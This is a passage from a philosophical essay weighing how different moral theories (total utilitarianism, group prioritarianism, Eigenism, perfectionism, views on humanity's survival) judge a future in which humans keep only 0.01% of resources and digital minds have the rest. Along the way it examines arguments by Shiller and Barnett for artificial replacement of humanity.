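On Newberry's figures, a 0.01% share of digital lives is still 100,000 times the biological maximum. A share that small exceeds the biological maximum only if the resources for one biological life can support more than 10,000 digital lives. At Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 to 1, it would equal only 1.2% of the biological maximum.

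It also depends on whether copies count, because filling the share with uploads of people now alive would mean copying each of them an enormous number of times. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If so, copies would satisfy someone who wants as much human experience as possible, but they might not satisfy someone who wants as many different people as possible. That person would need new digital people who were not uploads of anyone, and would have to decide whether they were human.

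The calculation so far counts only lives within the human share, but a man who counts uploads because of their psychology has no obvious reason to care who owns the computers. If digital minds used half of their 99.99% share to run human-like minds, he would get about half of his maximum, even though humans owned almost nothing.

A person may also count digital lives for much less than human ones, with each digital life worth *w* biological human lives. On the figures from Bostrom and colleagues, policy A is worth 10<sup>35</sup> if all the humans are biological, while policy C is worth about 10<sup>31</sup> + *w* × 10<sup>58</sup>. Policy C is therefore better whenever *w* is greater than about 10<sup>−23</sup>. On Newberry's figures the threshold is about 10<sup>−9</sup>, so C would still be ten times as valuable as A to someone who thought one human life worth a hundred million digital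 lives. Many people who favour humans would reject this result, but to do so they must either give digital lives practically no weight or deny that the value of lives grows in proportion to their number.

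## Impartial aggregative ambitions and flourishing digital minds

A total utilitarian gives a digital life the same weight as a human life that goes equally well, so the small-share proposal ought to suit her. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Her ambition counts well-being wherever it occurs.
2. Digital minds have well-being.
3. They produce more of it than humans do from the same resources.
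4. She does not need to own or direct those resources herself.

If all the resources would produce 1 unit of well-being when given to humans and *k* units when given to digital minds, then policy A is worth 1, policy B is worth *k*, and policy C is worth 0.9999*k* + 0.0001. At Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 to 1, C is worth about 120 times as much as A and about 0.01% less than B.

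Premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs. If digital minds were exactly as efficient as humans, all three policies would be worth the same, and a total utilitarian would lose nothing by accepting C. She does worse under C than under A only if digital minds are less efficient than humans. Their greater efficiency gives her a positive reason to want humans to have less.

Premise 1 is true of total utilitarians by definition, though perhaps not of everyone who claims to be one. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) contrasts total utilitarianism with "human species preservationism", the view that what matters most is that the human species continues. The two views usually agree about disasters. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a universe with no complex life, which is terrible on either view. But AI systems that replaced humans would probably build a civilisation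 of their own. Someone who thinks such a replacement would be as bad as the asteroid, however happy the AI systems were, cares about more than the sum of well-being.

### How sure she has to be

If a total utilitarian is unsure whether digital minds have well-being, she can multiply the value of their well-being by her credence, *p*, that they have it. Policy C is then worth 0.0001 + 0.9999*pk*, which is more than policy A is worth whenever *pk* is greater than 1. At a ratio of 120 to 1, any credence above 0.83% is enough. With a credence of 10%, C is worth about twelve times as much as A.

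The possibility of bad lives lowers the expected value of C. If she thinks digital minds have a 40% chance of good lives and a 30% chance of equally bad ones, the net figure is again 10%, and C is again worth about twelve times as much as A. But the expected value doesn't show how risky the choice is. If one digital mind of a certain design feels nothing, all its copies probably feel nothing too. A person with a 10% credence therefore thinks C will most likely produce a universe in which humans flourish on one ten-thousandth of the resources and nothing else of value exists.

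The calculation seems more troubling when the credence is tiny. On Bostrom's figures, the same resources could support about 10<sup>23</sup> times as many digital lives as biological ones. If a philosopher's ambition was linear, she would have to rate C about a thousand times better than A even if she gave only a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance that silicon could feel anything. Many people would say the reasoning has gone wrong if so small a chance can determine what happens to the universe.

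Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar case. One option is a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives in our solar system. The other is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. A linear view strongly favours the gamble. *The Saturation View*, an essay MacAskill published in 2026 with the research organisation Forethought, lists this "fanaticism" among the major problems of the total view. A person could avoid it by ignoring very small probabilities or capping value, but would then no longer be maximising the expected sum of well-being.

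The objection is strong for anyone almost certain that digital minds cannot have well-being, but much weaker for someone whose credence that they can is 10% or 50%, because prudent people often act on chances of that size. Barnett offers one reason for a credence well above zero. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different nervous systems, it may not be especially rare. This is only suggestive, since both nervous systems are made of neurons.

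The right credence in premise 2 also depends on what well-being is. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a system can have preferences, in the sense of goals that explain its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Someone who thinks well-being consists only of satisfied preferences might therefore be almost certain of the premise, while someone who thinks only experiences matter might give it 50%.

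### Three theories want three kinds of mind

The same disagreement causes more trouble for premise 3. Hedonists think well-being consists in pleasant experience, preference theorists think it consists in getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists think goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also count in their own right. All of them want a sick child cured, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that they mostly agree today because things like health, money and education are useful on any of the theories. Engineers who could design a mind from scratch could no longer rely on this agreement.

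Each theory therefore favours a different kind of super-beneficiary. A hedonist would favour minds that never tire of pleasure. A preference theorist might be content with minds that want a particular red button pressed at least once, another of Shulman and Bostrom's examples. Some preference theorists exclude unreasonable desires, such as a man's obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, and would want minds with more reasonable desires than the button-pressing one. An objective-list theorist might want minds that have never done anything wrong and that pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing interest.

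| Digital mind | Hedonist | Preference theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels constant bliss and has no other faculties | Excellent | Worth little if it wants nothing | Worth little, since pleasure is at most one good among several |
| Wants a red button pressed once, and feels nothing | Worthless | Excellent, unless the desire is too silly to count | Worthless |
| Completes vast projects and enjoys them mildly | Wasteful | Good if the projects succeed | Excellent |
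| Lives much as a happy human does | Wasteful | Wasteful | Good |

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, explains why the gap would grow. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot, in any direction, will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Similarly, a life engineered for ever more pleasure might end up as undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer preferences left to satisfy, so beyond some point, making it better by the hedonist's standard would make it worse by the preference theorist's.

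This can make the 99.99% figure far too high. Suppose hedonists design the digital minds in policy C, and an objective-list theorist thinks these minds do 1% as much good per unit of resources as the minds she would have designed. Then C gives her about 1% of her maximum. If her own designs would be 120 times as efficient as humans, C is still slightly better for her than A, at 1.2 units against 1. But if she rates the hedonists' minds at 0.1%, C is worth only 0.12 units, and she would do better if humans kept everything.

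Moorhouse and MacAskill think ratings that low are plausible because they expect a few uses of resources to be vastly better than almost all the others, much as a few books sell far more copies than the rest. They have no direct evidence that this is true of digital minds. Low ratings would also be less of a problem if designers built minds that were happy, got what they wanted and had friends. Such a mind might score quite well on all three theories, though it would probably not be the best mind on any of them.

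Total utilitarians who agree about well-being could still disagree about how large the minds should be. Shulman and Bostrom note that if a mind's well-being grows more slowly with size than the resources it needs, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total, and insects may already have a greater total capacity for well-being than humans. If well-being grows faster than the resources needed, a few giant minds would produce the most. It would be something of a coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient. A hedonist who accepts policy C because she imagines a civilisation of cheerful digital people may therefore be imagining one that wastes resources by her own standards.

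A larger human share of resources would not by itself give any of these people what they want. If the digital minds are of the wrong kind, raising the human share from 0.01% to 1% helps the objective-list theorist only if those humans use the extra resources for minds or lives she values. Her main complaint is about who designs the digital minds, which makes premise 4 relevant.

### Wanting good done and wanting to do it

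Two donors might both want to eradicate malaria. If another charity eradicates it first, one is delighted, while the other is disappointed because he wanted to do it himself. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes only by the well-being in them, so someone whose only ambition is to maximize total well-being should react like the delighted donor. Someone who wants to be *the person who* filled the galaxies with happiness wants a role that very few people can have. Policy C might give that role to digital minds and leave him disappointed, however much happiness there was.

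Even the delighted donor might want to keep control if she thought other people would do the job badly. Forethought distinguishes between wanting to do whatever is best and wanting a particular thing that one believes is best. Someone who wants to do whatever is best would change course if she learned that something else was better. A total utilitarian of this kind might be glad to leave the design of new minds to digital minds that were better than humans at ethics. One who is committed to hedonism whatever the arguments show has more reason to want a guarantee.

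Barnett doubts that human control would be any better for the total utilitarian. He argues that few humans are total utilitarians, that most people want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and that humans usually create other conscious beings to use them, as with farm animals. Most people also want to preserve wild places, whereas a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds in their place. He concludes that alignment, the work of making AI systems share human preferences, may be roughly neutral from a total utilitarian point of view.

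Some utilitarians reply that at least a few humans share their values, whereas nobody knows what AI systems would value. They add that people trying to create well-being would produce far more of it than economic work would as a by-product. This difference seems too important to leave out of the estimate, because if the best uses of resources are vastly better than ordinary ones, a small group of committed utilitarians could matter more than everyone else's spending combined. Barnett answers that AI systems trained on human writing would pick up human moral concepts and could be more utilitarian than humans are. That is possible, but a total utilitarian who accepts policy C still has good reason to ask for some say in what the digital minds are like.

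### From sharing to replacement

If all four premises hold, policy B is slightly better than policy C. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) defends something close to B. It argues that once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humans should arrange their own extinction and leave the resources to these creatures. Shiller assumes engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and to leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty.

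Shiller's argument doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. He starts from the common belief that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by continuing to warm the climate. On this view, the harm is wrong even though climate policy affects who is born, so the people who suffer from a warmer climate might not have existed without it. He then argues that there is no clear moral line between refusing to make the future much worse and choosing to make it much better. He concludes that humans should greatly improve the lives of future beings if they can do so with little sacrifice, and that they can do this by having artificial descendants instead of human ones.

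Shiller rules out force and suicide. Human numbers would instead dwindle over the generations, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species" but leaves open whether it is a duty, since people may have a right to have human children if they want them.

The argument's weakest claim is that replacement would do little harm to humans. Shiller finds no weighty justification for people's attachment to their own species, but people can suffer from a loss whether or not their attachment is justified. If most people would find it terrible to be among the last humans, replacement would harm them greatly. The benefit is also harder to assess in a very large world. On one crowded planet, humans might use a large share of the resources that artificial creatures could have used better. Under policy C,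 human extinction would give digital minds only 0.01% more resources, though that could still mean an enormous number of extra lives, as Häggström argued about the Milky Way.

Barnett goes less far. He writes that if AI systems that do not share human preferences are more "utility-efficient" than humans, utilitarianism may favour creating them even if humans die out as a result. But he does not think people should be strict utilitarians. He thinks extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and that it would not be far worse than the same billions dying of ageing over several decades.

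### Other ways of adding up

A person can combine the well-being of different beings in ways other than adding it up. In 2024, the philosopher Frank Hong imagined that the resources for one happy human life could instead support ten digital lives, each with 100 times as much well-being. He showed that most familiar views about how to combine well-being favour replacing the human life with the digital ones.

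To scale his example up to the three policies, suppose there are enough resources for 10,000 humans with one unit of well-being each. Policy C then has one human and 99,990 digital minds. The average view ranks populations by their average well-being. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, which the table represents by adding the square roots of each being's well-being. A critical-level view counts only the well-being above some minimum in each life, here half a unit.

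| View | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | C as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,999,001 | 99.99% |
| Average | 1 | 100 | 99.999 | 99.999% |
| Prioritarian | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,901 | 99.99% |
| Critical-level | 5,000 | 9,950,000 | 9,949,005.5 | 99.99% |

A prioritarian gives a human more weight than a super-beneficiary who would gain equally, because the human would be worse off. But ten new lives, each better than the human's, still add more value than the human life did. Hong points out that this is true even if the prioritarian doesn't count any well-being above the best human level, because ten lives at that level are better than one.

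The table's result for the average view depends on digital minds greatly outnumbering humans, so that humans hardly affect the average. Suppose digital minds instead put all their resources into one giant mind, which shared the universe with eight billion humans. Although the humans would use only 0.01% of resources, average well-being would be only about one eight-billionth of the giant mind's, and the average view would count almost all the potential value as lost. Someone who holds this view could accept a small human share of resources only if there were also few humans relative to digital minds.

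#### Person-affecting views

Person-affecting views value making people happy but give less or no weight to creating happy people. On a strict version, premise 1 fails because the well-being of beings whose existence depends on our choice is no reason to create them. How much a person loses under policy C then depends on whether her hopes for those who already exist are satiable, like a long and happy life for each of them, or linear, like as much well-being for them as possible.

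Shulman and Bostrom observe that once digital minds exist, the question of whether to create them no longer arises, and their interests count like anyone else's. Someone could therefore oppose creating super-beneficiaries and later think that they should have nearly everything.

Strict person-affecting views also have the awkward implication that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Hong adds a more technical problem by comparing a world without a digital mind called Siri, a world where Siri is happy, and a world where she is happier still. If adding happy Siri left the world exactly as good as before, then adding the happier Siri would make it better. Strict views deny this, so their defenders have to say that worlds with different people cannot be compared at all. Weaker versions avoid this by giving existing people only some extra weight,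 but then enough super-beneficiaries can outweigh existing people.

#### Suffering and variety

Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering gains nothing from a galaxy of blissful minds. Policy C worries her because engineers who can build minds capable of superhuman bliss can probably build minds capable of superhuman misery too. She has no particular reason to prefer policy A, since humans also suffer and make animals suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that, from some suffering-focused perspectives, it would be best to leave most of the universe unsettled. On a related view, the future only needs to contain more good than bad overall. As Shulman and Bostrom note, people who hold this view might want enough happy super-beneficiaries to offset the lives that go badly, but they would not need to fill the universe with them.

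MacAskill's saturation view, which he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, gives weight to variety, because each further life of the same kind adds less value. The total view instead recommends making as many copies as possible of whichever digital mind scores best, as Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains. On the saturation view, humans who kept 0.01% of resources in a universe of nearly identical digital minds might contribute much more than 0.01% of its value. But digital minds of other kinds could also add variety, so humans would have no special claim. A comment on Forethought's newsletter objects that once there are enough lives of perfect bliss, the view could favour making many of them barely worth living so that one person could have a tiny pleasure of a new kind.

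### Group prioritarianism

Hong proposed a different view, group prioritarianism, which applies the prioritarian idea to whole groups. He took it as given that sacrificing humanity to utility monsters would be wrong, and looked for a theory that explains why while valuing nothing except well-being. His formula for two groups is:

*O* = *g*(*w*<sub>s</sub>(*x*<sub>s</sub>)) + *g*(*w*<sub>h</sub>(*x*<sub>h</sub>))

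Here *x*<sub>s</sub> and *x*<sub>h</sub> are the percentages of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and to humans. The function *w* gives the total well-being that each group gets from its resources, and *g* converts that well-being into a contribution to overall goodness, *O*. Because *g* flattens out, the more well-being a group already has, the less each additional unit adds to *O*.

In Hong's main example, super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and *g* is the square root. The best division then maximises √(1000*x*<sub>s</sub>) + √*x*<sub>h</sub>, where the two shares add up to 100%. The maximum occurs when the super-beneficiaries' share is 1,000 times the human share, so humans get about 0.1%. Replacing more humans with super-beneficiaries beyond that point makes the world worse, even though it increases total well-being.

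When Hong assumed super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient, the best human share was 0.01%, the same as in policy C. He called this striking, but the result depends on his choice of function. With a logarithmic function, the best human share is half, however efficient super-beneficiaries are.

| Efficiency of super-beneficiaries relative to humans | Best human share, square root | Best human share, fourth root | Best human share, logarithm |
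|---|---|---|---|
| 120 times | 0.8% | 17% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 4% | 50% |

Hong supports the view with cases in which groups seem to matter. Suppose a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears five units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans one extra unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall would produce twice as much well-being, but many people think building it would be worse. He also thinks the view can explain why people might owe reparations to a group that was oppressed in the past and is now as well off as everyone else.

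The theory depends heavily on what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form a single group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. Both favour replacing humans. Hong suggests that the groups should be those that help explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If there were a thousand such groups, the logarithmic version would give humans about 0.1% of resources, instead of the 50% they would get if there were two. Hong says that people have to define the groups partly by asking which divisions of resources seem right, so someone who is unsure how large the human share should be cannot use the theory to find out.

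Hong also needs a rule for new groups. Suppose a group has 1,000 units of well-being, and slight oppression of bald people splits it into two groups with about 500 each. If each group contributes the square root of its well-being, the total contribution rises from about 32 to nearly 45, so oppression seems to have improved the world. To avoid this, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups cannot be compared. This means that creating super-beneficiaries doesn't make the world better, but also that the oppression doesn't make it worse. Group prioritarianism therefore offers a way to divide resources once humans and super-beneficiaries both exist, but no way to judge whether a shared world is better than one with only humans.

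### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, rejects premise 1 directly. He proposes that an agent should multiply each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to the agent, and then add up the results:

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Connectedness, *c*, is the fraction of the agent's "pattern" that a being carries. A person's pattern includes her memories, values and relationships, and a community's includes its laws, history and shared projects. When several beings carry the same piece of information, they split the credit for it, so a thousand copies of one memory together count for no more than a single copy. A utilitarian sets *c* to 1 for everybody.

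Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster. He thinks this would betray the city, because the monster has no part in the city's shared life. He objects to replacing humanity on the same grounds. Trillions of generic AI systems, he argues, would share little with humans beyond things like language and common knowledge, and the credit for what they did share would have to be divided among all the AI systems and humans.

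His derivation starts with *N* people who have high well-being and adds *M* newcomers who have low well-being. If *f* is the fraction of the community's pattern that the newcomers share, the change in value is approximately:

Δ*S* = *M*/(*N* + *M*) × *f* × (*w*<sub>low</sub> − *w*<sub>high</sub>)

The first factor never exceeds 1, however large *M* becomes, so increasing *M* alone cannot make up for low well-being. The change is negative because the newcomers take credit from people who are better off.

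This is a good answer to a plan to replace happy humans with a vast number of barely happy AI systems. But super-beneficiaries are better off than humans, so the same formula can favor replacing humans with them. Suppose humans have one unit of well-being each and carry the whole pattern, for a value of 1. Digital minds with 100 units each would be worth more than that, even without any humans, if together they carried just over 1% of the pattern. AI systems that had learned from human writing might well carry that much. Hendrycks also offers a version that gives priority to the worse off. If it used the square root of well-being, the digital minds would need to carry just over 10%.

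Eigenism still gives a reason to keep humans, since they carry parts of the pattern that nobody else carries. In the same example, a world with both humans and a very large number of digital minds is worth about 1.99, nearly twice as much as a world with either alone. But humans can carry their pattern if they can live well on a small share of resources, so the theory is a much stronger objection to policy B than to policy C. Eigenism is also partial by design, so a community of digital minds could use the same formula to give humans very little weight. This is why Hendrycks wants people and AI systems to build long shared histories before the AI systems become powerful.

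## Ambitions to maximise human lives, human excellence and human culture

Suppose a total utilitarian counted only humans. On this species-restricted total view, policy C is worth only 0.01% as much as policy A, just as it is for the man who wants as many human lives as possible.

Other people want large families, great art, the survival of the species, or a faith that reaches the whole world. Many of these ambitions need far less than hers, though they can sound just as unlimited.

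### Human lives

Even for her, the comparison with policy A can mislead, because humans might not be able to use all those resources without digital minds. If refusing to create digital minds kept humans on Earth, she should choose C without hesitation. On Bostrom's assumptions, Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, while the human share under C could support 10<sup>31</sup>. She has reason to prefer A only if humans could settle the stars without digital minds, perhaps with AI tools that feel nothing.

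Digital minds might also find ways to support more humans on the same resources. But C would beat A only if their inventions multiplied the number of lives by more than 10,000 and humans could not make the same inventions under A, which seems unlikely.

She may also not want exactly what her theory recommends. On the restricted total view, a large enough number of human lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of wonderful ones. Derek Parfit called the unrestricted version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Value and population size* (Hurka, 1983) offers one way to avoid it, proposing principles on which extra people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. People formed the intuition behind these principles in a world of millions and then billions. If it is right, the value of extra people probably fades long before 10<sup>31</sup> lives,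 and a small share would then be nearly as good as everything.

*The diminishing marginal value of happy people* argues that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on the total and average views. One strange consequence of the compromise is that, if past people count towards the population, the value of having a child today depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. This is a problem for a theory of which worlds are best, but a person describing her own ambition can say that she cares most about the first trillion people.

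Pronatalists, who want people to have more children, rarely ask for as many humans as possible. Elon Musk was worried about having too few people when he wrote in 2022 that population collapse from low birth rates is "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". Jeff Bezos told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that he would love to see a trillion humans in the solar system. Bostrom's figures imply that a 0.01% share could support 10<sup>24</sup> biological humans at once, a trillion times as many.

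In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, Ord (2014) makes a more philosophical case for a larger population, arguing that people who worry about population growth overlook its benefits. These include "the joys and loves of human lives" and the ability of more people to share the same ideas and inventions. The second benefit doesn't require the extra people to be human, since a digital inventor's vaccine works as well as a human's. The first benefit might require this, depending on whether digital minds can love. Ord thinks neither total nor average utility can weigh these benefits properly, so his argument doesn't commit him to maximising the number of lives.

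Religious texts vary more in whether they set a limit. In Genesis, God tells the first humans to "be fruitful, and multiply, and replenish the earth", and a full Earth would seem to complete the task. The Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, gives each man a quota of two children, which the school of Shammai said must be two sons and the school of Hillel a son and a daughter. Maimonides later held that a man who had met the quota should still go on having children while he was able, and named no number that would be enough. A hadith in Abu Dawud's collection names no such number either. In it, the Prophet Muhammad urges men to marry loving and fertile women, because he will take pride in his community's numbers before other nations.

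A duty with no stopping point can lead to unlimited growth even if nobody wants a galaxy full of people. Suppose every couple has four children, so that the population doubles every 30 years. Eight billion people would become 10<sup>24</sup> in about 1,400 years, which is as many as 0.01% of the resources could support. If humans had all the resources, they would reach the limit only 400 years later. In practice, growth would have to slow much sooner, because ships cannot travel faster than light. Someone who wants every family to be large forever therefore cannot have this under A either, because the universe's resources are finite. Leaving most of them to digital minds would only make him give up his ambition somewhat sooner.

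### Human excellence

Bezos wanted a trillion humans because they would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins at any given time. This ambition differs from wanting more lives, because it values people for what the best of them achieve.

Perfectionism is the view that excellence is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes two main versions. Human-nature perfectionism values the development of capacities that belong to human nature, while objective-goods perfectionism values things like knowledge and friendship without deriving them from human nature. Thomas Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993) defends the human-nature version and identifies human nature with the properties essential to humans as living things. According to Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity*,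 these include physical capacities, theoretical rationality and practical rationality. A sprinter develops the first, a geologist the second, and someone who plans and carries out a difficult rescue the third.

#### Whether excellence can be good enough

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) argues that people treat happiness and excellence differently. Suppose you have eaten a good lunch and could get a free chocolate bar nearby. You would enjoy it, but you do nothing wrong by staying where you are, because you are already content. But if Bach could pass any reasonable threshold of musical achievement with a small effort, it seems wrong to say that he has no reason to develop his talent further. Hurka also notes that the Olympic motto is about being faster, higher and stronger, not reasonably fast, high and strong.

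A person can aim at the very best she can do and still have little use for the resources of a second star, so long as her talents have limits. Bach's duty is to develop his own talents as far as they will go, which takes teachers, instruments and time, and he did it on the resources of an eighteenth-century town. Ambitions for excellence may therefore be compatible with the small-share proposal, even though they can seem like the ones that never reach "enough". The Stanford Encyclopedia also suggests that objective-goods perfectionists can accept a threshold, because a successful life may need only a certain amount of friendship, knowledge and beauty.

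The conflict is larger for someone who wants to maximise excellence across humanity, and it depends on how she combines the excellence of different people.

#### Adding up excellence or prizing the best

An ambition to maximise the sum of everyone's excellence is linear, so a 0.01% share keeps 0.01% of the value. In his 1993 book, Hurka rejects simple addition because enough people with trivial accomplishments would then outweigh a few great ones. He finds this even more repellent for excellence than for happiness. He prefers a view between adding and averaging, on which additional people add less and less value.

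Someone else might care only about the greatest achievements. Hurka attributes this view to Nietzsche, who wrote as though society exists for the sake of its few most excellent members. *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) argues that Nietzsche's texts do not support this reading. On this view, having only a small share matters much less than it does when achievements are added up, because the best of a large group is usually not much better than the best of a somewhat smaller one.

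Suppose talent follows a bell curve. Among the roughly 10<sup>11</sup> people who have ever lived, the most talented would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average. Among 10<sup>31</sup> people, the expected figure is about 11.7, and among 10<sup>35</sup> it is about 12.4. The greatest human under policy C would therefore be 94% as far above average as the greatest under policy A, and the improvement on the greatest human so far would be about 87% as large.

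The result changes if extreme talent is more common than a bell curve implies. Under a power law with exponent 2, doubling the level of talent cuts the chance that someone exceeds it to a quarter of what it was. With exponent 4, the chance falls to a sixteenth. The expected talent of the best of *n* people then grows roughly as *n* raised to the power of one over the exponent.

| What counts | Value kept with a 0.01% share |
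|---|---|
| Everyone's excellence, added up | 0.01% |
| The greatest individual, if talent follows a bell curve | 94% |
| The greatest individual, under a power law with exponent 4 | 10% |
| The greatest individual, under a power law with exponent 2 | 1% |

Nobody has a unit for measuring excellence, so it is hard to say which row is right. Sprinting looks more like the bell curve, or something with a hard limit, since no number of extra runners would produce a human who runs 100 metres in two seconds. Fame and book sales look more like a power law, but they measure how many people notice an achievement, which is a poor guide to its quality.

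A middle position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "prioritarian" perfectionism, counts everyone's excellence but gives extra weight to greater achievements. (Confusingly, ordinary prioritarianism favours the worse off.) Someone who holds this view can lose more from having a small share of resources than someone who simply adds up everyone's excellence. Suppose one person's excellence grows as the square root of the resources spent on her, and its value grows as the fourth power of her excellence. Value then grows as the square of resources, so the best plan is to spend everything on one person, and a 0.01% share of resources keeps only a millionth of 1% of the value. This extreme example requires human excellence to keep growing with resources forever, and a person who consumed a galaxy's output might no longer be recognisably human.

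Some perfectionists mainly want the best kinds of achievement to survive. Parfit suggested that a change that brought a great net benefit could still be for the worse if it involved "the loss of one of the best things in life". Thomas Nagel held that no acceptable form of equality would let haute cuisine vanish merely because not everyone can have it. Such perfectionists need not lose anything under Policy C, since a very rich human community could keep every fine restaurant and orchestra that exists now.

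#### Whether digital minds could be excellent

Hurka's account seems to exclude digital minds from human nature, since they are not human and may not count as living things. But theoretical and practical rationality do not obviously require a biological body. A digital mind that understood physics and carried out long, complicated plans would have developed much of what Hurka values in humans. *Prudential Perfectionism* states the basic idea of perfectionism more generally, as "the good for an x is flourishing as an x". On that formula, a digital mind could flourish as a digital mind, which would be good for it but would not be *human* excellence.

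Philosophers disagree about whether it would have to be conscious. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit describes Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini as holding that large language models probably lack consciousness but have well-being on objective-list theories. Veit replies that only sentient beings can have well-being. A perfectionist could agree with Veit about well-being and still admire an unconscious system's theorem, because some perfectionists think great works have value apart from anyone's life. A perfectionist with that view loses little under policy C and may gain a great deal.

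Digital minds could also make human achievements less valuable. In *Perfectionism*, Hurka discusses a "single-peak" view that values the first achievement of a good above later ones. If being first matters, a human who proves a theorem on Friday achieves less if a digital mathematician proved it on Monday. More resources for humans would help only if they let humans finish first, which seems unlikely against minds that think thousands of times faster.

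Human-nature perfectionism is less vulnerable to this. The human who works out the proof on Friday exercises her reason just as fully as if nobody had proved it before. Chess players have kept training and competing since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A human can therefore keep developing her abilities with a small share of resources, though she may lose the chance to contribute new knowledge.

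### The survival of humanity

A person can care deeply about humanity without wanting there to be more humans, just as someone can want pandas to survive without wanting as many pandas as possible. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts two explanations of why human extinction would be so bad, beyond the deaths it would cause. One is that it would prevent an enormous number of flourishing lives, and the other is that humanity is itself a valuable thing that people should conserve.

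Johann Frick defends the second kind of explanation in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017). He holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth valuing for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are. The fitting response to such a thing is to sustain it. A museum that owns a Vermeer should keep it safe, not try to acquire as many Vermeers as possible.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people's existing values and attachments give them reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue under conditions in which humans can flourish. In a review of the book, Greaves lists Scheffler's four kinds of reason: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Reasons of interest arise because many activities would lose their point if humanity were about to end. For example, a scientist who spends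 her career on a cancer treatment that will take a century to perfect needs there to be patients then.

Digital minds could supply some of what Scheffler's reasons require. If a composer needs future listeners for her work to seem worthwhile, digital listeners might be enough. Digital minds would not be enough for the cancer researcher, or for someone whose reason is love of humanity, unless that person came to see some digital minds as part of humanity.

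Policy B would defeat the ambition for humanity to survive, while policy C could satisfy it almost completely. A single planet might be enough, and the human share has room for 10<sup>15</sup> planets. If a hundred settlements each had an even chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing them all would be less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But their fates may not be independent, because a war with the digital minds could destroy every settlement at once. Human defences would then depend on how strong humans were relative to the digital minds, so someone who cares only about survival may want a larger share for protection.

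She also has to decide whether she wants humanity to survive for a very long time or for as long as possible. If people could store energy perfectly, Bostrom's figures imply that the 0.01% share could sustain a million humans for about 10<sup>27</sup> years, and all the resources could sustain them for 10<sup>31</sup>. The ambition to survive as long as possible is linear and loses 99.99% under policy C. Scheffler's reasons seem to give it little support, because the cancer researcher needs humanity to survive for centuries, and hardly anyone's projects depend on what happens after 10<sup>27</sup> years.

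The philosopher Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of its final few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour letting the species end, which could leave those generations with a tragic choice. If he is right, this would support giving the humans alive at the time enough resources to continue the species for as long as they want, but it would not support reserving galaxies for people who may never exist.

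### Preserving works and keeping practices alive

Ambitions for human culture come in at least three forms. A person may want to preserve its works, such as paintings and cathedrals. She may want people to keep a practice alive, as families do with a language when they speak it at home. Or she may want a culture to spread as widely as possible.

The first two are examples of what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value it contains. One is to value it as the particular thing it is, as when an art lover wants *this* Vermeer to survive even if destroying it would produce a slightly better painting. The other is to value it for its relation to oneself, as a widow values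 her wedding ring above a finer one. He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their wishes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that contains the essay, notes that the bias is not absolute, so a large enough gain could still justify replacement.

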